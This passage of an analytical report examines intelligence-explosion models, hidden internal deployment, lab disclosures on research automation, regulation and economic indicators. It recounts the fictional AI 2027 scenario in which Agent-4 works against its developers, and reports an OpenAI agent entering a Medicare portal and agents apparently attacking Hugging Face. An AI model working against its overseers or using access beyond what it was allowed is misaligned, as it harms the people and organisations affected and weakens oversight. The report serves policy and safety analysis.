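| Computer vision, adjusted (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models poorly specified, and they call for experiments designed to measure r. A commenter on their post would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its difficulty learning continually.

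### Too few chips for the experiments

Forethought also estimated how much faster progress would be at the start if a laboratory replaced each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The laboratory would have 900 times as much research labour but no more chips. Forethought's formula assumes that extra labour can partly make up for scarce experiments, and it predicts that progress would be about 15 times as fast. If every new idea instead needed the same large test, the extra researchers would add nothing once all the chips were in use.

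According to Tadepalli, estimates of how well labour can replace computing power in AI research range from not at all to very well. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, thought having a tenth of their computing power would slow them by only 40 percent. This suggests that computing power is a mild bottleneck, but the researchers were guessing about conditions they had not worked in.

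To be cautious, Forethought used a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8. It also assumed that software would reach its limits after 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at recent rates, and that the company would never pause to check safety or let people catch up. In its simulations, better software alone had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. Forethought has little confidence in the exact figures, but a company could complete such a takeoff on chips it already had.

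### The time each round takes

At r = 2, the tenth doubling in the simplest model takes five days, so any training run would have to fit within that time. Ord (2026) builds a model around this difficulty in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time one pass through the feedback loop takes the "generation time". It might be seconds for improving the program that directs a model's work, months for a better way of training models, and decades for a new generation of chip-making machines.

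Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time, the length of each round of improvement, shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the gains per round. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the system's current ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after 15 months, but it stays finite at every date. The continuous version, the hyperbolic equation that the early Singularity writers used, reaches infinity after three months.

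Ord therefore expects growth in any explosion to accelerate while AI takes over the work and shortens each round, then settle into a fast exponential when the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally level off. Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about shortening the rounds. They point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so laboratories might keep speeding them up.

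A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but not necessarily a takeoff. If every doubling in the r = 2 example took at least a month, ten doublings would take 16 months instead of 13. Ord similarly argues that if AI only sped up research tenfold and growth otherwise followed its usual pattern, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

Ord also shows that no measurement over a limited period can establish whether growth will become infinite without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. If an AI's measured ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, many economic models would imply a curve heading for infinity. But if the same pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. He suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report their generation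 times, which outsiders cannot easily observe.

### More researchers or better ones

Most estimates of r treat a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a given stock of chips can do on those tasks.

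Let L be the number of human researchers, X the AI labour available, measured in equivalent researchers, and α the share of tasks that AI can do. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Research output then cannot exceed either of two limits:

L + X

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

The upper expression is the total supply of labour, and the lower one is the limit set by tasks that only people can do. If σ is 0, it gives the same maximum speed-up, 1/(1 − α), as Davidson's compute-centric model.

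Suppose a laboratory has 100 people and AI labour equivalent to 900 more, and σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's value. If AI can do half the tasks, research can go at most about six times as fast as it would with people alone, however many chips the laboratory adds. If AI can do 90 percent, the tasks left to people would allow research to go more than 300 times as fast, but the total labour supply limits the speed-up to ten times. A lasting explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve quickly.

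Tadepalli calculates a separate version of r for each. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first by the logarithm of the second gives an r of 1.07, just above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli relies on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully 50 percent of the time. The horizon doubled about every 131 days from 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The resulting r is 3.45.

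METR's tests use self-contained tasks, so they may underrepresent projects that take researchers months. If each doubling automated only about 30 percent of the remaining work, the low end of Tadepalli's range, r for capability would still be about 1.4 with his other central values unchanged.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 percent of the simulations, and its rate of improvement accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

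Estimates of that rate differ widely. One, based on the prices of open models, is that the computing power needed for a fixed score on science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another, limited to improvements that work equally well at any scale, is a gain of about 9 percent a year. Used alone, the first would give an r of 1.4 and the second an r of 0.1. Most past gains came from changes that help more as computing power grows. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might therefore find far fewer improvements than the historical record suggests.

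Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. It also assumes that AI never automates all research, and it counts better-than-human judgement about what to study only as an efficiency gain. Those two assumptions could make an explosion look harder than it is. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish capability from efficiency, but they focus on measuring how strongly progress responds to research inputs. Their approach requires fewer assumptions, although Tadepalli's can make more use of historical data.

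### When the loop includes chips

If the software loop stalled, AI could still help to make better chips or more of them. Writing for Forethought in 2025, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished three types of intelligence explosion. In the first, AI improves only software; in the second, it also improves chip technology; and in the third, it improves chip production as well. The types would involve different numbers of people and leave different traces.

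| What AI improves | Who has to take part | Likely outward traces |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One laboratory, using the chips it has | Less computing power for customers, fewer publications, unexpectedly large jumps between released models |
| Chip technology | Chip designers, equipment makers and existing factories as well | New designs, changed orders to suppliers, much faster chips on sale |
| Chip production | Builders, mines and power companies as well | New factories and power stations, rising prices for materials, faster economic growth |

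The types that are hardest to hide are also likely to be the slowest. A laboratory can test a new algorithm within days, but a chip factory takes years to build. The types could also follow one another. A company might reach superintelligence with software alone and attract public attention only afterwards, when it began ordering factories.

### Learning from real use

Some writers doubt that a laboratory could get that far without the rest of the economy. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce an AI that is superhuman in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving on its tests without getting much better at anything else.

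His main reason is that skills require practice. Programmers have put vast amounts of their actual work on the internet, where an AI can learn from it. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Even an AI that learned a thousand times more efficiently could not learn those jobs without the relevant data.

Reed also doubts that simulation could fill the gap, because the laboratory would not know whether its simulated practice was any good. He cites evidence from SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects, that the projects' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. The problem is worse for many commercial skills, because nobody knows what customers will prefer until they choose.

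The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes a possible alternative, which he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of an AI would work in many jobs, learn from each and pool what they learned. This explosion would be widespread by definition and hard to miss. It could still be fast, because every copy could have a new skill soon after one copy learned it.

Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, made a related economic argument in 2025. They expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not research. According to Forethought, they also doubted that a software-only explosion could improve algorithms more than about tenfold. Forethought expects improvements of at least several factors of ten.

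Reed's argument is strongest for skills such as running a company or negotiating a treaty, where an AI can learn what works only by trying it in the outside world. It is weaker for tasks where a computer can check the answer. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, and an AI could practise mathematics or hacking in a similar way. It could also test a new training method by training a small model. Reed makes an exception for coding, where AI companies are their own customers. An isolated AI might therefore become superhuman at AI research and hacking while remaining a poor manager, and that could be enough to make it dangerous.

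One objection to Reed is that the laboratory could build an AI that learns on the job as people do, then release it to pick up everything else quickly. Reed answers that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. But he concedes that an AI company could build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras. Although this would be slow and expensive, a few thousand people under contract might be able to supply the data without the technology spreading through society.

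AI companies also need money from customers or investors. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Three more years at that rate would multiply it by about 90. A company could pay for that only if it had very large sales or investors who expected such sales.

A software-only explosion would avoid this expense, but it would have to make up for the lost growth in computing power. Forethought assumes that this growth has produced half of recent AI progress, so without it software would have to improve twice as fast to maintain the recent pace. The lowest initial speed-up in Forethought's range would only maintain that pace, while the median would quadruple it. Even a company that depended on customers to pay for new chips could sell them an older model while using its best one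 privately for research.

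## Progress inside the laboratories and who can see it, 2025-2026

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, as defined in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Every new system is internal for some time, but Stix and colleagues expect the most capable ones to stay internal for longer, possibly for as long as they are in use. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do their work may be worth more to its owner than to any customer. Selling it would also help rivals, while keeping it internal could let the leading company extend its lead.

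The same model can also do more inside the company than outside it. Staff may use it with fewer safeguards and let it work on code, data and chips that customers cannot access. An outsider who tests the released version can learn a good deal about the model but much less about how its developer uses it.

### What the release gap hides

The release gap is the time between a laboratory first having a capability and the public learning of it. A company can close the gap without releasing anything by publishing test results for a model that only its staff can use. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guesses, without offering data, that the gap is typically three to nine months.

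OpenAI's latest flagship model, Astra, shows how hard the release gap is to measure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), experiments with Astra-class models were running in July 2026, and on 7 August the company tightened security because of early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Reuters reported OpenAI's public warning about this the same day. According to AFP, selected customers began to get access on 3 September, about four weeks after the public learned of the possible danger. But the release gap began when Astra first had these abilities, and the dates do not show when that was.

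How much a gap conceals depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every T months and the gap is G months, the best internal system is ahead of the best one the public knows about by a factor of

hidden lead = 2^(G/T).

| Release gap | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
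| 9 months | 1.7 | 4.8 | 512 |

The middle column is close to the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon. At that pace, if the best public model could handle ten-hour tasks, a six-month gap would mean that the best internal model could handle tasks of about 28 hours. If the time horizon doubled every month, the same gap would mean that the best internal model could handle 640-hour tasks, or about four months of full-time work, even if the company had become no more secretive.

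The formula assumes steady growth. In an intelligence explosion the doubling time itself would shrink, and outsiders would be seeing an earlier, slower stage of growth. In the simplest software loop described earlier, with r = 2, the first doubling takes four months and ten doublings take about 13. Suppose the public is always six months behind. When the laboratory completes its tenth doubling, its software is 1,024 times as good as at the start, but the public has seen only the loop's first seven months. Software improved about 4.6-fold in those months, compared with about 3.5-fold at the old pace. An outsider could easily attribute the difference to one unusually good release.

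These factors describe growth in whatever quantity is doubling and are not multiples of intelligence or danger. For example, running 64 times as many copies of a system may matter a great deal for research that can be divided into small tasks, but hardly at all for a problem that none of the copies can solve.

### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which the release gap determines who gets a say. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finishes Agent-2 in January 2027. The system triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, and OpenBrain keeps it for internal use. Only the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, some American officials and Chinese spies know what it can do. China steals the model a month later.

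In July OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of its next system, and the public sees a remarkable product. By September the company has Agent-4, which speeds up algorithmic progress to about 50 times the pace of human researchers alone. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when someone leaks a memo about signs that it is working against its developers. At that speed, even a one-month delay covers about four years of progress at the human rate.

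In the story, the public knows that AI is advancing quickly because people use it at work, argue about jobs and follow the company's launches. But until the leak, almost nobody knows that the company has a much more capable system than the one on sale. The scenario is not evidence that events will follow this course, and its speed depends on a strong feedback loop. But it shows that heavy public use of AI would not by itself close the gap between what the public knows and what the company has built.

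### Reasons for secrecy, and who would find out anyway

Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will try to keep it quiet even while it is automating their research, because they will worry about a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and a government shutting them down or slowing them. Security would also be a legitimate reason for secrecy. A hostile state that stole a system able to speed up AI research could catch up quickly, so a company might restrict knowledge of the system as an ordinary precaution, and its own government might ask it to.

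He argues that this would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of their warnings to act on. He used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race, but he changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway.

Money is one obstacle to such a plan, but a company could pay its bills by selling an older model and show investors its progress in private. The need for customers would be a larger obstacle if systems could learn certain skills only from millions of real interactions, as Reed argues. Kokotajlo accepts that this kind of training would be hard to conceal and says he would be glad if it proved him wrong about secrecy.

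Employees could also speak out. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary recounts in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure helped bring fears about AI's dangers to wider attention. Such a warning reaches people easily because it needs no proof. Someone who claimed that an intelligence explosion had begun would find it harder to convince the public, which has heard many exaggerated claims about AI, and the documents that might settle the matter would be confidential.

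Progress is harder to hide from rivals and foreign governments. Companies with similar methods and chips can guess what a competitor can do, and they hire each other's staff. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out even if the American public does not, much as Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project.

Data centres are too large to hide, but seeing one does not reveal what its chips are doing. After the new security rules of 7 August, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, and the amount given to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Someone watching the power supply would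 probably have missed a major change in what the laboratory was working on. A shift from serving customers to private research could be just as hard to see.

Together these obstacles make it unlikely that a company could hide a takeoff from everyone, but they are much weaker reasons to think the public would know. A major investor, a rival's chief scientist and a foreign intelligence service could all be well informed while a parliament was still debating last year's models. Each of them might have reasons to stay silent, so the number of people who know is a poor measure of how observable a takeoff is.

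### What the laboratories published in 2026

The leading companies have so far been more open about automating research than Kokotajlo's prediction might suggest, but he was writing about AGI, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says it has fully automated research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised in May 2026 to publish more detail on how AI was speeding up the company's work. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the company's new code in May.

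The share of code written by AI is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because an AI may write many lines where a person would have written a few, and because typing code is only part of research. Anthropic compares Claude to an employee who starts by fixing a specified fault, later gets a goal and works out the approach, and finally decides which problems deserve attention. A rising share of code could reflect progress at only the first stage.

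Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, is meant to measure the later stages as well. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

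The word "leads" can be misleading, because a person still chooses the task at AL4 and watches over the result. The 26 percent is the share of work done with little help and does not measure who sets the company's direction.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic built the measure from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledges in its post that it used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders cannot reproduce the measure without the records, and the figure could be too high or too low if a model misjudged its own contribution.

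Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. This is compatible with the index, as an example with invented speeds shows. Divide the work by the hours it would have taken people: 26 percent that Claude leads, 64 percent on which it collaborates and 10 percent on which it does less. If the first part now goes five times as fast, the second 1.3 times and the third no faster, the whole takes

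0.26/5 + 0.64/1.3 + 0.10 = 0.64

of the time it used to, a speed-up of about 1.6. If the first two parts go ten times and twice as fast, the speed-up is about 2.2. The index would be the same in both cases. Progress in AI also depends on computing power for experiments, so it would probably speed up by less than the labour does.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on the dangers of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Part of the case rested on a survey of staff about their use of the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse questions. METR's own earlier trial with programmers had shown that people can badly misjudge whether AI is making them faster. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating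 all of it, which is the possibility that matters most for an early warning.

The review was also out of date in one respect when METR published it in May. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that it covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that Anthropic already had. A careful review takes months, so if models improve quickly, reviewers will always be assessing the previous model.

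OpenAI published its own figures on 6 September 2026, which Fortune (2026) called an unusually detailed picture of automation inside a leading company. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

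OpenAI supports the claim with records of how its research staff use AI agents:

| What OpenAI measured | Result | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of agents | 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in mid-August | An agent that runs for eight hours may achieve little |
| Use by the median researcher, ranked by usage | More than $600 a day at customer prices | OpenAI's own costs may differ, and spending is not output |
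| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest in August since records began in January 2025 | Available computing power also grew |
| Help on successful tasks of four to eight hours | People stepped in at least once in over half | An AI classifier judged success |

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a tiny fraction, which fits its statement that people still set research priorities. But it measured output in tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces, and deciding what to study can take far fewer tokens than writing the code to study it. An agent could therefore begin to influence the important choices without changing this fraction much.

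Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is more modest but more convincing, because people had no obvious reason to change this habit except that the agents were helping. OpenAI concludes that agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

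The two companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of work and OpenAI's 3.1 is a ratio of hours. OpenAI could have a high ratio with a low share, or the reverse. Each company chose what to count, collected the data and decided when to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress towards self-improving AI in public.

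### The Medicare portal

Incidents reveal abilities that a company has not published, but outsiders can take months to learn of them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received the report in September.

By the formula above, systems that double in capability every four months would have improved by a factor of 1.4 to 2 in that time. If they doubled monthly, the factor would be 4 to 16. A government would then be planning its defences against systems much weaker than those already running.

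The AI company Hugging Face was attacked the following month, from 11 to 13 July, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. So outsiders can sometimes learn of an event quickly if it harms someone who is watching closely and willing to disclose it, although they may not know that an AI was behind it.

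Two cases are too few to show how long such delays usually last, and unnoticed or unreported incidents are missing from the record. But the two cases are evidence against the assumption that a laboratory always knows more than everyone else about what its systems are doing.

### What the rules make visible

Governments have begun to require some disclosure, but most of the rules concern safety and only touch on the pace of research. The table shows where the rules stood in October 2026.

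| Rule or pledge | What the company must show | To whom | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework | The public | Reviewed yearly | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, unless they agree another schedule | In force since January 2026 |
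| EU code of practice | A safety framework and a report on each covered model | The European Commission's AI Office | Model report by about the time of release | Voluntary code, though the law behind it is binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Its safety framework, and safety incidents | The public for the framework, the state for incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
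| Embedded evaluators | Internal processes, systems and data | Outside evaluators | Continuously, once they are in place | Planned |

SB 53 addresses internal use most directly. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. They also send the state quarterly summaries, which are kept out of public records. An official who read each summary on the day it arrived could still be three months behind, long enough for a capability that doubles every month to grow eightfold.

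The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. A company whose research had become five times as fast would have to disclose this only if it judged that the change created such a risk. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but the definition mostly requires death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. An agent entering a government portal without hurting anyone would not obviously qualify.

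The European Union's AI Act applies earlier in a model's life, sometimes before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, a training threshold of 10^25 operations. Signatories to the code of practice, who include most leading Western companies but not Meta, then agree to submit a report describing the model, its risks and its expected uses, including its use in developing other models. The code also sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for first reports of serious incidents, depending on the harm. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's underlying duties with fines.

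Legal coverage is weakest for a model that never goes on sale. The AI Act's preamble says the Act's duties should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether building the next commercial model is such a process. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. SB 53 instead defines deployment as giving a model to third parties and addresses internal use explicitly.

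New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law, though legislators amended it in 2026 to match that law more closely in other respects. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it will provide no information about incidents in 2026, but WXXI News reported in October that developers have to register from November. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

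Embedded evaluators could see much more than these laws require. Anthropic plans to bring in people from several outside organisations and, according to Ghaffary, give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own employees. Raj lists their tasks as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key measures. The news agency ANI reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could notice an acceleration within days and would not depend on the company's choice of statistics.

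How much the evaluators' access helps the public depends on what they may say and who can remove them. If they report just to the company, only a few more people learn of its progress. If they can publish a warning without the company's consent, they could cut the release gap to weeks, even for a model that never goes on sale. No law guarantees their access, so a company could withdraw it when an independent account of its progress matters most.

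Kokotajlo proposes that once a company's systems reach an agreed score, the company should publish its best internal results on every capability measure of interest and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it is still using internally. He accepts that this would let some dangerous people learn things sooner. But many more experts could look for faults in the systems, and legislators would know how capable the systems were while the company was still using them to build the next ones.

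## What the public record shows in 2026: use, output, jobs and data centres

Until AI laboratories have to publish their best internal results, outsiders depend on surveys, official statistics, company accounts and satellite images. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of these are the right things to watch, because AI changes society only when people use it.

### AI as a normal technology

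*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out this view. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet. The paper predicts that AI will also transform the economy, but over decades. It separates the invention of methods, such as language models, from the applications that developers build with them and from people's decisions to adopt those applications. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits adoption into two stages, each with its own measures and limits on speed.

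| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Standard tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Trials of people working with and without AI | Capable systems can still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
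| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to set the pace because a better model does not remove obstacles outside the model. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, so hospitals have good reason to test such tools slowly. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI's effects would be gradual even if it learned to improve its own design, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong in that case.

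In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that the most eager adopters set the pace, not the most careful ones. Hospitals spent years on prediction tools, but doctors simply opened ChatGPT. Each side can cite a survey that supports its view, and the figures are far apart. Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

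Alexander's better argument is that AI companies also adopt AI. They face little regulation, know the technology well and can start using a new model as soon as it works. If AI speeds up their research, it does not matter to them how slowly hospitals adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the system this research produces would still face the same external obstacles. Both could be right, because AI could advance quickly inside laboratories while the economy takes decades to change.

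They would then still disagree about whether such a system could do great harm before it spread. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that an attacker does not need to go through slow organisational adoption. Their argument from diffusion therefore covers jobs and growth but not cyberattacks, for which they rely on a separate argument that societies can strengthen their defences.

Slow diffusion so far is also limited evidence about what will happen later. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

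### Firms, workers and hours

The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. The bureau surveys firms every two weeks, which makes this one of the quickest official measures of AI use anywhere.

The trend is harder to read because the bureau changed its survey question. In November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), it stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether the firm used it in "any of its business functions". About 9 percent of firms used AI under the old question in mid-2025, and about 18 percent did under the new one at the end of the year. Poleg's public chart of the series shows the two questions as separate lines so that readers don't mistake the jump for a rise in adoption.

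The new wording gives a cleaner trend. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. If the share kept rising at that pace in a straight line, half of all firms would be using AI in nearly five years. It would take about three and a half years if adoption followed the S-shaped curve that new technologies usually follow.

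The share also depends on whether one counts firms, employees or individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms had 32 percent of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work. Large firms use AI more, and some people use it at firms that have not officially adopted it.

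These figures don't measure how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, according to Narayanan's slides. The slides also give an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percent, exactly a quarter of the share of hours. The estimate therefore amounts to assuming that AI makes an hour of work with it 25 percent more productive. If AI agents now do several times as much per hour, the gain could grow even if the number of users stayed the same.

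A firm that goes from asking AI occasional questions to running a hundred agents still counts as one firm using AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* shows some of this change. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

Firms have become good at predicting their own adoption of AI. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 percent used it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. These forecasts can show ordinary diffusion about six months ahead, but they cannot reflect plans for models that managers do not know exist.

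Details on how firms use AI come out more slowly than the headline figure. On 7 May, the Census Bureau released answers it had collected from November to February (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026).

### Productivity and output

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which published it on 5 November, five weeks after the quarter ended. Productivity was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier.

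Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, so it is weaker evidence for an effect of AI than it first appears. The Polish newspaper Parkiet, in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, gives the bureau's revised annual figures as 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025. Growth was therefore fastest in 2024, when fewer firms used AI than in either of the next two years. Uncounted investment could be holding down the later figures, as in the productivity J-curve, but almost any disappointing figure could be explained this way.

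Revisions also limit what one quarter's data can show. The bureau raised its second-quarter figure by 0.7 percentage points, from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. If AI were adding half a point a year to growth, the effect would be smaller than that revision, and economists would need several years of data to be confident of it.

A broad takeoff would show up much sooner in the same release. Nonfarm business output was 2.3 percent higher than a year earlier, and at that rate it would double in about 30 years. Christiano's slow takeoff requires world output to double in four years. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which fits one of Nordhaus's tests.

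### Young workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University first reported a decline in jobs for young workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers, to compare workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.

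The 19 percent is a gap between groups, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the exposed group fell from 100 to 90 while the comparison group rose from 100 to 111, the gap would be 19 percent.

Critics mainly question whether AI is the cause. Hiring of young programmers began to fall in 2022, when few firms used AI. Interest rates rose that year, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford team answers that the gap persists when they compare workers within the same firm and when they leave out technology companies. These checks account for shocks that hit a whole firm, but not for a shock that makes every firm cut junior programmers first. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, compared recent changes in the mix of American occupations with changes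 in earlier periods and found no clear disruption since ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the Stanford finding, because national totals could miss a decline confined to one age group in a few occupations.

Since March 2025, the form that companies use to notify New York State of large layoffs has included a box to tick if AI was involved (Willison, 2026). Employers may not admit that it was, and a firm that hires fewer graduates without making large layoffs does not file the form.

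### More code, but not much more software

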